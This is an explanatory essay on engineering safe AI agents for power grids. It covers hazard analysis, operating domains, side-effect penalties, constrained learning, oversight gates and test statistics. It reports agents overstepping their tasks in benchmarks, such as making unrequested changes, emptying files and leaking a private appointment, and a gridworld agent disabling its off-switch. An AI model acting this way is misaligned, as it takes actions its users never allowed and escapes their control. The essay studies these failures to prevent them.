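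Some limits apply to sequences of actions. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of STPA to a language model agent that resolves calendar conflicts. In its example, a user books an appointment at a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases, and the agent moves a work meeting to make room and emails colleagues the reason. Reading the calendar and sending email are each harmless alone, but together they reveal the appointment to the user's colleagues.

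Doshi and colleagues turn such hazards into four kinds of rule for sequences of actions: those the system always blocks, those it requires, those it allows without asking, and those a person must confirm. For a grid agent, the system could block any closing command on a line with an open work permit and require a fresh reading after every generator command. It could allow all power-flow studies and ask an operator to confirm any action that would leave a hospital with only one supply route.

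Doshi and colleagues tested the calendar rules on a formal model of the agent's tools. Without the rules, the analysis program quickly found ways to leak private data. With them, it found none in the sequences it searched, up to a fixed length, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The result is preliminary, since the rules depend on private data being labeled correctly and the researchers had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a working agent.

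### The operating domain

The checks rely on predictions that are trustworthy only under tested conditions. The operating domain is the range of conditions for which engineers have assured the agent, and the agent must hand over control outside that range. Al-Refai and colleagues trace the idea to ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, which calls for defining the domain, detecting when the system leaves it and switching to a safe fallback. For the agent in the example, the domain might cover transfers of up to 300 MW with at most one line out of service, measurements less than ten seconds old and no storm warning.

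Experiments can show where the boundary should lie. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to learned controllers, whose reasoning nobody can read from a diagram. It splits the task into phases and disturbs the controller in each one to see what goes wrong. The test case was a simulated delivery drone that had to fly around a tree.

| Wind speed | Successful flights |
|---|---|
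| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s, around obstacles like those in its training. A cluster of three trees had cut its success rate to 90% even in still air. The evidence for these limits is thin because they flew 20 runs per condition, and a drone that fails 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 20 without a failure.

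A bigger problem is that the drone came closer to obstacles than the 0.25 m minimum even in still air, on flights that all counted as successes. Coming too close was the first hazard on the researchers' list, so the drone was breaking a safety limit inside the domain they had called safe. They added a training penalty for flying too close but have not yet published the results.

An agent can sometimes detect that it has left its domain by comparing each measurement with its permitted range. This check misses untested combinations of permitted values. For example, a transfer of 290 MW, a line out of service and a heatwave may each be within range even though nobody has tested them together. Engineers can catch these combinations by limiting how far the current state may be from the nearest tested one. The agent can also compare predictions with results. If the network model predicted 150 MW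 on each of two lines and the meters read 158 and 142, neither line is overloaded, but the model is wrong about something and the agent should stop switching.

The agent also has to stop early enough for an operator to take over safely. Suppose an operator needs ten minutes to take over and the power transfer can rise by 5 MW a minute. An agent assured up to 300 MW must then start the handover at 250 MW. Engineers should also choose stopping points in advance, since an operator who takes over midway through a switching sequence may be worse off than if the agent had never started it.

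The agent itself can change. Rismani and colleagues found a type of cause that traditional STPA seldom considers, in which retraining or an update changes what an AI system can do and its safeguards don't keep up. Similarly, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the AI model's actual capabilities and autonomy. The simplest way to apply this to a grid agent is to make the model's version part of the operating domain, so that a supplier's update suspends the agent's authority until engineers repeat the tests.

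### Harm that no single agent causes

Suppose ten agents manage battery charging or other flexible demand behind the same lines. Each reads that the lines have 100 MW of spare capacity and decides to add 20 MW. Every request passes its check because 20 MW is less than 100 MW. Together, the agents add 200 MW and exceed the limit by 100 MW.

All ten agents may then detect the 100 MW overload and each withdraw its 20 MW. That leaves 100 MW spare again, so each agent adds 20 MW. Demand swings between 0 and 200 MW for as long as they keep reacting together, even though no agent has broken a rule that applies to it alone.

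*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour that arises from the interaction of a system's parts and cannot be deduced from the parts alone. In one of its scenarios, trading agents on a smart grid move as a herd and make the energy market volatile. The paper constructs these scenarios to identify risks and does not measure how often such events happen. The data centres in Virginia, however, show that many copies of one design can act on the same signal within seconds.

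STPA can find such conflicts if the other controllers are on the diagram. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) describes an early attempt to have ChatGPT perform STPA on a system that manages electricity demand. One unsafe action ChatGPT listed was a local controller acting to increase demand while the central controller was acting to shed it. But the list also wrongly included misread sensor feedback, which is a cause of unsafe actions.

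One remedy is to make agents reserve capacity before they act. If a shared ledger starts at 100 MW and each agent reserves 20 MW, the ledger reaches zero after five reservations and rejects the sixth. The ledger must check and subtract in a single step, because otherwise two agents could both reserve the last 20 MW. It also needs a rule for when to release the reservations of agents that crash. If it releases them too early, other agents could reserve capacity that the crashed agents' equipment is still using.

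On a real grid, spare capacity depends on where power is added, because 20 MW at one point loads each line differently from 20 MW at another. The ledger therefore has to run the flow and N-1 checks on the new action together with all reserved actions. Giving each agent a fixed share of 10 MW avoids this complexity if the shares are safe in every combination, but an agent that needs 20 MW can't get it even when the other nine are idle. Letting agents act one at a time, with a fresh measurement before each action, is also safe but slow. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar trade-off, in which controllers working in parallel react faster but may make wrong assumptions about one another, while a chain of command coordinates better but depends more on each link.

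Google has something close to a ledger for the agents that help run its data centres. As Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues explain in *AI in SRE*, to divert traffic from a group of machines, an agent must send a request to a separate control system. That system checks for other actions in progress, verifies that enough capacity is available and enforces a rate limit across all callers, human or AI. The paper doesn't mention reservations, so it isn't clear how the system handles simultaneous requests.

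### No list is complete

The list this work produces will probably be incomplete. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider it infeasible to anticipate every side effect at design time. Hochstein expects the problem to grow, because more capable agents will behave in more complex ways without becoming more humanlike. Leveson and Thomas say their four categories of unsafe action are provably complete, but analysts must still fill in the table under each category, and they can list only the situations they think of.

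Nobody knows how much a typical analysis misses. Rismani and colleagues, Doshi and colleagues, and Senczyszyn and colleagues all report hazards they found, but none followed an AI system in service to count the ones they had overlooked. Rismani and colleagues warn that results depend on the analysts' values and assumptions, and suggest that different people do the analysis and compare their lists.

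Such a comparison could also give a rough estimate of how many hazardous situations both teams missed, using the same overlap method as for the incident repositories. If one team finds 40 hazardous situations, another finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The teams have found 46 between them, so about four are missing. The true number is probably higher, since engineers with the same training tend to overlook the same things.

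A language model can serve as another analyst, but its work needs checking too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools for hazard analysis and finds hazards such as unlogged model calls, governing rules that change between runs, and reports issued with unresolved errors.

Engineers can also reduce the damage from gaps in the list by using default-deny permissions, which let the agent do only what somebody has explicitly allowed. If the analysts forget an action, the agent can't perform it, which usually causes an inconvenience rather than an accident. This is probably the best single reply to the objection, but it doesn't cover permitted actions in situations that nobody foresaw, such as the leak involving the calendar agent, which had permission to use every tool involved.

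A preference for reversible actions helps with some of those situations. An action counts as reversible only if the agent can undo it before the harm occurs, without breaking another limit in the process. Opening a line passes this test if the only danger is a slow overload, but not in the three-line example at 300 MW. Designers can also penalise an agent for changing anything its task doesn't require, listed or not, as the next section discusses.

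Engineers should also add to the list with experience, and they can learn from near misses as well as accidents. In a near miss, the system enters a hazardous state but nothing bad follows, as in the drone's close passes or the weeks when Google's quota cut was pending. On the three-line grid, every minute without N-1 security is a near miss, and a computer can log it. If one follows an action that passed every check, a limit is missing or the network model is wrong. Somebody has to receive the log and have the authority to suspend the agent while they find out which.

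## Building an agent that avoids side effects

Any list of safety limits will have gaps, so it would help if the agent were also careful about things nobody thought to list. An early idea was to train agents with a general penalty for changing their surroundings, so that they learn to make a change only when its benefit to the task outweighs the penalty.

### Penalties for change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, score each step of a learned controller as

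score = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state that the designers compare the current state against, d measures how far apart the two are, and β scales the penalty for that difference. The agent can still cause damage when the reward exceeds the penalty, so it can break eggs to make an omelette, but it won't knock over a vase to save a few seconds.

One simple choice for d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But an agent that has broken one vase can never get back, so breaking another 99 costs it nothing extra. Relative reachability fixes this by counting what the agent has put out of reach:

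d = (1/|S|) × Σ_s max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

S is the set of all possible states, |S| is the number of states, and R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (already there). If the designers ignore travel time, R is 1 for any reachable state. Suppose there are eight states, and the agent could have reached all of them from the baseline but can now reach only six. Then d is 2/8, or 0.25. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in gridworlds, small simulated floor plans made of squares. The simple measure let the agent push a box irretrievably into a corner. With relative reachability, the agent took a longer path and left the box movable.

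Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent some extra goals that it never pursues and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

score = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect for extra goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The scale is the sum of these totals after doing nothing, and λ plays the same role as β. The extra goals need not relate to side effects. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and as few as five were enough in their gridworlds. The penalty covers gains as well as losses because an agent that disables its own off-switch gains the ability to achieve more.

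The simplest version still disabled the off-switch, because most of the effect appeared only after the step that the penalty examined. Turner and colleagues suggest simulating further ahead. The three-line accident is a worse case of the same problem. If the agent's model contains only its own actions, opening a line at 300 MW makes no state unreachable, since the agent can close the line again, so relative reachability without travel time is zero. A model that included random line failures would reveal the danger, but someone would have to think of including them.

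### Why doing nothing is a poor baseline for a grid

Using the agent's starting state as the baseline for side effects gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that would have happened without it. In one gridworld, this baseline led the agent to take a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it. An agent running a power grid, with the grid's state at midnight as its baseline, would have a similar reason to resist the morning rise in demand.

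Another possible baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had never acted. In a second gridworld, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. It then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent and an intact vase counted as a departure from the baseline. The stepwise inaction baseline removes this incentive by comparing each action only with skipping that action. With this baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility avoided the bad behaviour in all three main gridworlds.

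Penalizing an agent only for outcomes worse than those of doing nothing has a flaw that matters a great deal on a power grid. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. Spilling coffee in the car is no loss compared with a crash, so the agent is not penalized for it.

Suppose a storm takes out one of the three lines while they are carrying 330 MW to the city. As before, the other two overload, and if nobody acts the city loses all 330 MW. The agent could raise generation in the city by 20 MW, which brings both lines back within their ratings, or it could cut off 100 MW of customers. The table uses one extra goal, keeping customers supplied, and measures the attainable utility penalty in megawatts.

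| Response | Supply kept | Penalty compared with doing nothing | Penalty compared with raising generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise generation in the city | 330 MW | 330 | 0 |
| Cut off 100 MW of customers | 230 MW | 230 | 100 |
| Do nothing | 0 MW | 0 | 330 |

When the penalty is measured against doing nothing, the best response has the largest penalty and the blackout has none. Penalising only losses, as relative reachability does, removes the penalty for the rescue. It also removes the penalty for cutting off 100 MW of customers, because they would have lost power anyway. Only the penalties in the last column rank the responses correctly.

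That column requires somebody to define a sensible standard response. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" for the car but think such baselines are hard to define for tasks in general. Grid operators are better placed than most because they have written procedures for many disturbances, but the agent still lacks a good baseline when no procedure covers a disturbance.

### From gridworlds to language model agents

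Exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states. A power grid with 186 lines, each open or closed, has about 10^56 combinations of switch positions, even without counting differences in demand. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that such measures work only in relatively simple settings like gridworlds, partly because they need an agent's surroundings to be observable.

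The idea has since reached language models in a changed form. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the Q-values with scores from several weaker models, called overseers. The agent takes the action a with the highest value of

U(a) − λ × Σ_i |q_i(a) − q_i(a₀)|

where U is the agent's own rating, q_i is the score from overseer i, and a₀ is a cautious baseline action. Nobody has to guess the right λ, because it changes after every action:

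new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the harm rate that the designers will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss is at most α plus an allowance for early mistakes, which shrinks as the number of actions grows. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

They tested the method on text adventure games whose moves are labeled for ethical violations such as stealing and deception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 served as overseers. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, the unconstrained player had a violation rate of 21.5%. A target of 10% lowered the violation rate to 10.9% and the average game reward from 54.0 to 49.0. A target of 5% lowered them further, to 6.2% and 39.5.

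This is probably the best evidence that a change penalty can work on a language model agent, but a control room would have trouble meeting the conditions of the proof. The proof requires a baseline action that is always harmless, and doing nothing is not harmless on an overloaded grid. It also requires the agent to learn of each loss, but a loss of N-1 security may go unnoticed.

The adjustment rule is also a problem. With a target of 1%, one violation raises λ by 0.99η and each safe action lowers it by 0.01η, so 99 safe actions cancel the increase. In a quiet month, the agent grows steadily less cautious until the next violation. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should complement monitoring of individual actions.

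### A ceiling on the average

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps harm separate from the task reward, so the designers don't have to decide how many cleared codes are worth one overload. The agent learns to

maximise E[Σ_t γ^t r_t] subject to E[Σ_t γ^t C_t] ≤ limit

where r_t is the reward at step t, C_t is the safety cost, E means the average over many runs, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later steps count for less. Designers can also put the ceiling on the average cost per action. If C is 1 for an action that breaks a safety limit and 0 otherwise, a ceiling of 0.01 sounds strict. It still permits one violation in every 100 actions, which is one a day for an agent that makes 100 decisions a day.

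Those violations could also all occur on one day in every hundred. Lowering the ceiling helps only if the difference is detectable during training. An agent that exactly met a ceiling of 1 violation per 100,000 steps would break a limit 0.1 times on average in 10,000 training steps.

*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, March 2026) describes a controller that relieves overloads by changing how lines connect at substations. One neural network estimates the future reward of each action, and another, the safety critic, estimates its future safety cost. This cost combines the share of lines loaded above their ratings with the share of points at bad voltage.

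Every 200 training steps, a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, reviews stored actions that earned a low reward and proposes alternatives. A simulator runs each valid proposal, and the controller learns from the results along with its other stored experience. Using the language model raised training time from about 5 hours to 35, but the finished controller runs without it.

The tests used two simulated grids, with 36 and 118 connection points. One comparison controller used ordinary reinforcement learning. Another replaced the language model with a physics heuristic, which tries a few plausible switching actions in the simulator and keeps the one that best relieves the overload. Each simulated step in the table lasts five minutes.

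| Grid | Controller | Average time before the run ended | Steps with an overloaded line | Steps with bad voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 points | Ordinary learning | 43 hours | 2.49% | 7.07% |
| 36 points | Physics heuristic | 43 hours | 0.45% | 3.99% |
| 36 points | Full method | 86 hours | 0.82% | 1.44% |
| 118 points | Ordinary learning | 8 hours | 1.03% | 4.34% |
| 118 points | Physics heuristic | 6 hours | 0.94% | 4.98% |
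| 118 points | Full method | 30 hours | 0.42% | 1.73% |

The full method is clearly better than ordinary learning, although the physics heuristic had fewer overloads on the smaller grid. None of the controllers is close to what a control room needs. On the larger grid, the full method had about one overloaded step and five steps of bad voltage per day. Its runs lasted 30 hours on average, although the shorter of the two run lengths in the paper is 72 hours. Percentages of bad steps also understate collapse, the worst event, because a run that collapses stops accumulating bad steps. The charts covering twelve months look much better, but Zhang and colleagues drew the days shown from the controller's best weeks.

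The safety ceiling probably also did little. The paper penalises an action when the safety critic's estimate exceeds a tolerated level, which it sets at 1. But the critic's output always lies between 0 and 1, so the penalty as printed would never apply. Unless the software differs from the paper, most of the improvement presumably came from the language model's suggestions and the simulator's checks on them.

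Even a working ceiling would have missed the three-line accident, because a constraint limits only what its designers chose to measure, and they had not included N-1 security. The cost is the number of lines currently over their ratings, and after the switching at 300 MW there are none. A line at 103% of its rating also adds as much to the cost as one at 200%.

### Learning what people care about

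People can also teach an agent which effects matter by correcting it. In one method Saisubramanian and colleagues describe, the agent learns a penalty from feedback and then minimises side effects within a slack, which is the amount of task performance its owner is willing to give up. If the best plan clears 100 maintenance codes a week and the slack is 5, the agent considers every plan that clears at least 95 and picks the least harmful. If all of those plans sacrifice N-1 security, the agent will still choose one of them. Saisubramanian and colleagues say the method is unsuitable for safety-critical effects because the task takes priority over avoiding side effects.

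Feedback is also expensive to collect, and it can be late or biased. Grid operators, moreover, can correct only what they notice. In the three-line accident, an operator who saw no overload might well approve the switching, and the agent would learn that the switching was acceptable.

Asking when unsure would help agents avoid side effects, but they seem to need separate training to do it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained small agents on the effects of their tools, but none of the trained versions learned to ask which contact the user meant when a request could refer to more than one.

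### How often current models cause side effects

Language model agents mostly get their safety rules from written instructions, and several benchmarks from 2026 measure how they behave on harmless requests. The broadest comparison of models, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program checked every change a model made against the task's list of permitted changes. In one task, the user asked for a reply to a customer's email complaint. Four of the 11 models replied but also added an unrequested comment to a related support ticket.

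Models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs. Many of the changes were mild, and only half of those runs affected anyone outside the organisation. The rate rose to 38.8% when the request was ambiguous, even though the models had instructions to ask in such cases. It was also about twice as high when the item was part of a series or had related records in another tool as when it stood alone. This is a concern for a power grid, where every line affects the others.

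*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 150 coding tasks. In one task, the agent has to append one file to another using a script that is safe to run repeatedly. The agent makes repeated runs safe by emptying the file it appended, which the user never asked it to touch.

| Model | Benchmark | Completed the task | Completed it with a side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
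| Gemini 3.1 Pro | *Task Success Is Not Enough* | 85.6% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | *Task Success Is Not Enough* | 88.1% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | *Task Success Is Not Enough* | 87.6% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | *Task Success Is Not Enough* | 90.5% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Chen and colleagues | 95.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Chen and colleagues | 89.3% | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Chen and colleagues | 97.3% | 56.2% |
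| Claude Opus 4.8 | Chen and colleagues | 98.7% | 72.0% |

Chen and colleagues reworded each task, up to five times, until a weaker model completed it and did harm, and they kept only the tasks where this worked. Their figures show that stronger models still do harm on tasks selected this way. They are not accident rates for normal work, and they don't mean that newer models are ten times more careless. The same caution applies to *SNARE* (2026), which searches for situations that provoke unrequested actions from coding agents and found them in 19.5% of tasks. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) is the closest to infrastructure work. It gave agents vague instructions for running software systems and also found them overstepping their limits with every model it tested.

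### What instructions can do

Telling an agent what it may touch helps keep it within its task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested pairs of prompts that were identical except for a passage stating these limits. Claude Code went beyond its task in 17.1% of runs without the passage and in none with it. Qu and colleagues conclude that an agent given the passage just follows the text and no longer has to work out the limits for itself. A statement of scope is therefore worth writing, but it protects only what its author thought to include.

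An instruction to ask first is more general. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, three models received an extra instruction to stop and ask before writing to outsiders or changing anything that the user hadn't named. On a harder subset of the tasks, unauthorised changes fell by 52% to 71%, depending on the model, but still occurred in 5% to 12% of runs. The share of completed tasks fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. (The section on checking actions describes a trial of safety instructions for voltage decisions.)

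In tests by Qu and colleagues, the software around the model affected how often agents went beyond their task more than the model did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in another agent program. OpenHands asks before it continues, while the other programs are more permissive. An engineer choosing a grid agent should probably spend more time on what the surrounding software lets it do than on small differences between models.

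### Where to spend the effort

All of these methods can make unsafe proposals rarer, but none guarantees that any given proposal will be safe. An agent that has improved from one unsafe proposal in 100 to one in 1,000 may still make an unsafe one next. An engineer who wants a limit to hold every time has to enforce it outside the agent.

Suppose 100 of an agent's 10,000 proposed actions are unsafe. The network model shows the danger in 99 of them but not in the last, because it records an open breaker as closed. Training the agent against this model eliminates 90 of those 99 unsafe proposals. Without a runtime gate, the training reduces the number of unsafe actions from 100 to 10. With a gate that uses the same network model, one unsafe action gets through both before and after the training, because the gate was already stopping the other 99.

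The training is still useful in the second case because it spares the operators 90 refusals, each of which could have left them to finish a job at short notice. But if the engineer wants fewer accidents, the money would be better spent on a separate measurement of the breaker.

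## Setting a failure-rate target and the amount of testing it needs

A separate breaker measurement makes accidents rarer, but somebody still has to decide how rare they must be and show that the agent meets that target. Setting the target is only partly an engineering decision. IEC (2022), the international body for electrical standards, defines tolerable risk as the risk society currently accepts in a given context.

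### From a tolerable blackout to a target

Suppose a utility and its regulator will tolerate one blackout caused by the agent every 100 years, and the agent carries out 10,000 actions a year. If every unsafe action caused a blackout, the target would be one unsafe action per million actions (100 years × 10,000 actions a year).

That is roughly the situation at 330 MW, where opening a line overloads the other two at once. At 300 MW, opening a line harms nobody unless a second line fails before the first is back. Suppose the line stays open for four hours and each of the other two trips by itself about once a year. The chance that one of them trips in those four hours is

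2 × 4 / 8,760 ≈ 1 in 1,100

So the agent could lose N-1 security 11 times a year, or in about 1 action in 900, and still cause only one blackout a century. The targets for these two limits differ by a factor of about a thousand, and both must be stricter if the allowance of one blackout a century covers the two limits combined.

The looser target depends on when the agent opens lines. If it tends to open them on stormy days, when trips are ten times as likely, the allowance drops to about one a year. Grid operators also generally treat N-1 security as a rule, rather than allowing a set number of violations.

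The target also has to allow for the number of copies of the system in service. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that even at civil aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure.

### Safety integrity levels

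IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The bands below come from the instrument maker PR electronics, and the per-demand column matches the risk-reduction factors in IEC's overview.

| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
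| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

The per-demand column applies to a safety function that has to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. The hourly column applies to functions that act more often or continuously, according to *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's safety regulator, HSE.

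This agent acts slightly more than once an hour, so a target of one failure in a million actions is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, which is SIL 1. Using the wrong column, with each action counted as a demand, would make the same target look stricter than SIL 4.

A level applies to a single safety function, such as "refuse any action that would overload a line", not to the whole agent. HSE does not let engineers claim a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years, for a control system they have not treated as safety-related. It typically assumes that an operator fails to take the right action 1 time in 10, or at best 1 in 100 if the alarms and training have been designed with exceptional care. Someone with less than four minutes per request presumably fails at a rate closer to 1 in 10.

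For a function that acts rarely, the rate of harm follows from a formula that Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* (2025) reprints from IEC:

rate of harm = rate of demands × probability of failure on demand

In IEC's example, a fatal accident would happen every 10 years without protection. A safety function that fails 1 time in 80 stretches this to 800 years. (One slide calls this function SIL 2, but IEC's own table makes it SIL 1.)

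A SIL also prescribes how to develop the software, but following those practices does not prove that the software meets the target failure rate. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that users of the standard still disagreed about what achieved reliability they could infer from those practices. There is no such graded scheme for AI agents, although Al-Refai and colleagues call for one.

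### How many clean trials

If an agent breaks a safety limit with probability p on each trial, the chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Engineers want an agent that is no better than p to have at most a 5% chance of passing, so they set

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and take logarithms:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, the required number of trials, n, is close to 3/p. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.74/p, because the chance of at most one failure in n trials is approximately e^(−np) × (1 + np), which equals 0.05 when np = 4.74. The table assumes 50 trials a day, nearly twice the agent's normal pace.

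| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failure | Time | Trials with one failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 6 days | about 470 | 9 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 60 days | about 4,740 | 95 days |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 164 years | about 4.74 million | 260 years |

The 2000 edition of IEC 61508 gives similar figures for software judged by its record in use. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 with 95% confidence takes 300 runs without a failure, and showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 99.9% confidence takes 690,000 (IEC, 2000).

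Here, "95% confidence" means that an agent whose true failure rate is exactly at the target would fail the test 95 times in 100. It does not mean a 95% chance that the agent meets the target. Even an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the target, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials, and so failing the test.

Engineers also have to set the number of trials and the number of failures allowed before they start. If they plan 2,995 trials, see one failure and only then decide to extend the test to 4,740, an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. If they repair the agent after the failure, they have to restart the count of trials from zero. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how much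 worse that fault might be.

### What the formula assumes

The formula treats trials as independent. If unsafe states come in runs of ten decisions, as in the heatwave example, 2,995 decisions contain only about 300 separate situations. A test with no failures then rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 100, rather than above 1 in 1,000.

Trials also have to represent the conditions of real use. A sixty-day trial in June and July will not include a January evening peak, however many actions the agent takes. An engineer can instead draw test cases from a full year of records, but these will still lack any situation that did not occur that year.

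The agent must stay the same throughout. This is difficult with language model agents because suppliers often replace models within months. Changes are also a known source of problems in ordinary control systems. IEC cites a study of 34 incidents in which changes after commissioning were the primary cause of 20%.

Finally, the test must notice every failure, including a loss of N-1 security that causes no overload.

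### The limits of testing

Butler and Finelli did this kind of arithmetic for flight computers at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails about once in 10 billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years with a single copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Finding and fixing bugs until the software reached this failure rate would also take too long. When they extended the improvement trend of six real programs to this level, they found that discovering just the last bug that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

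Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run without failure for some period, such as 60 days, should give it only an even chance of running that long again without failure. Debugging also brings diminishing returns, because frequent faults show up first, leaving the rare ones. In one command-and-control system, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

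Both papers' conclusions are somewhat less discouraging for a grid agent than for an aircraft. Butler and Finelli note an exception for systems that act slowly but that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes 0.1 seconds, their estimate of 1.14 million years of testing for a computer handling ten inputs a second falls to 32 years at one input an hour and 16 days at one a month. They set this exception aside because real-time systems seldom qualify, but an agent that switches lines about once an hour may well qualify, and its failure-rate target is far less strict than an aircraft's.

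Three million simulated trials at 0.1 seconds each take three and a half days. A language model agent that needs a minute per trial would take 5.7 years on one machine or three weeks on 100, at which point the number of trials is no longer the obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, and that the limit had become whether the test equipment and the program that marks the answers could be trusted. They also denied ever having proposed a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on the failure rate anyone can demonstrate, since that depends on the system and the evidence.

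### Starting with some confidence

Engineers usually know things about a system that its test record doesn't show. They may have verified part of the code or run a similar system for years. Bayesian inference turns this knowledge into a starting probability for each possible failure rate, then updates those probabilities after each trial. But when there are few failures, the result depends heavily on the starting probabilities, and hardly anyone can justify one for every possible failure rate.

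Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for much less. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some goal ε, and the calculation then assumes the worst beliefs consistent with that statement. With no failures, their result implies that reaching 95% confidence in a target p takes about

n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (p − ε)

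trials, where 19 comes from the odds of 95 to 5. Their example is self-driving cars. Showing that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers takes 275 million miles without a death by the ordinary method. It takes 69 million if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than people, and 476 million if that confidence is only 10%.

For the grid agent with a target of 1 in 1,000, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the true rate is at most 1 in 100,000 needs 755 clean trials, which take 15 days instead of 60. An assessor with 10% confidence needs about 5,200 trials. For a target of 1 in a million, strong confidence in a rate a hundred times lower than the target cuts the testing time from 164 years to 41. That saving is worthwhile, but 41 years is still too long for a trial on a live grid.

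The 90% confidence also needs to be justified, and Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem, without machine learning, that engineers can verify by conventional means. On a grid, that subsystem would be the runtime gate. Nobody could honestly claim 90% confidence in a language model by itself, because current models make unauthorised changes in several percent of office tasks.

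Strong starting beliefs increase the amount of testing needed after a failure. For a stricter target with one death on the record, the 90%-confident assessor needs 3.88 billion miles, whereas someone who began by treating every rate as equally likely needs 1.15 billion. A new version also needs extensive testing. If engineers are 99% sure that it is no worse than a predecessor with 69 million clean miles, they still need another 19 million. If they are only 80% sure, they need 170 million, more than the predecessor did.

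Testing may add less to confidence than it appears to. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst-case probability that a system will handle a given number of future demands correctly. Before any testing, an assessor who is 90% confident that an agent's failure rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000 actions can expect at least an 87% chance that its next 2,995 actions will be safe. After 2,995 trials without a failure, that minimum rises only to 94%.

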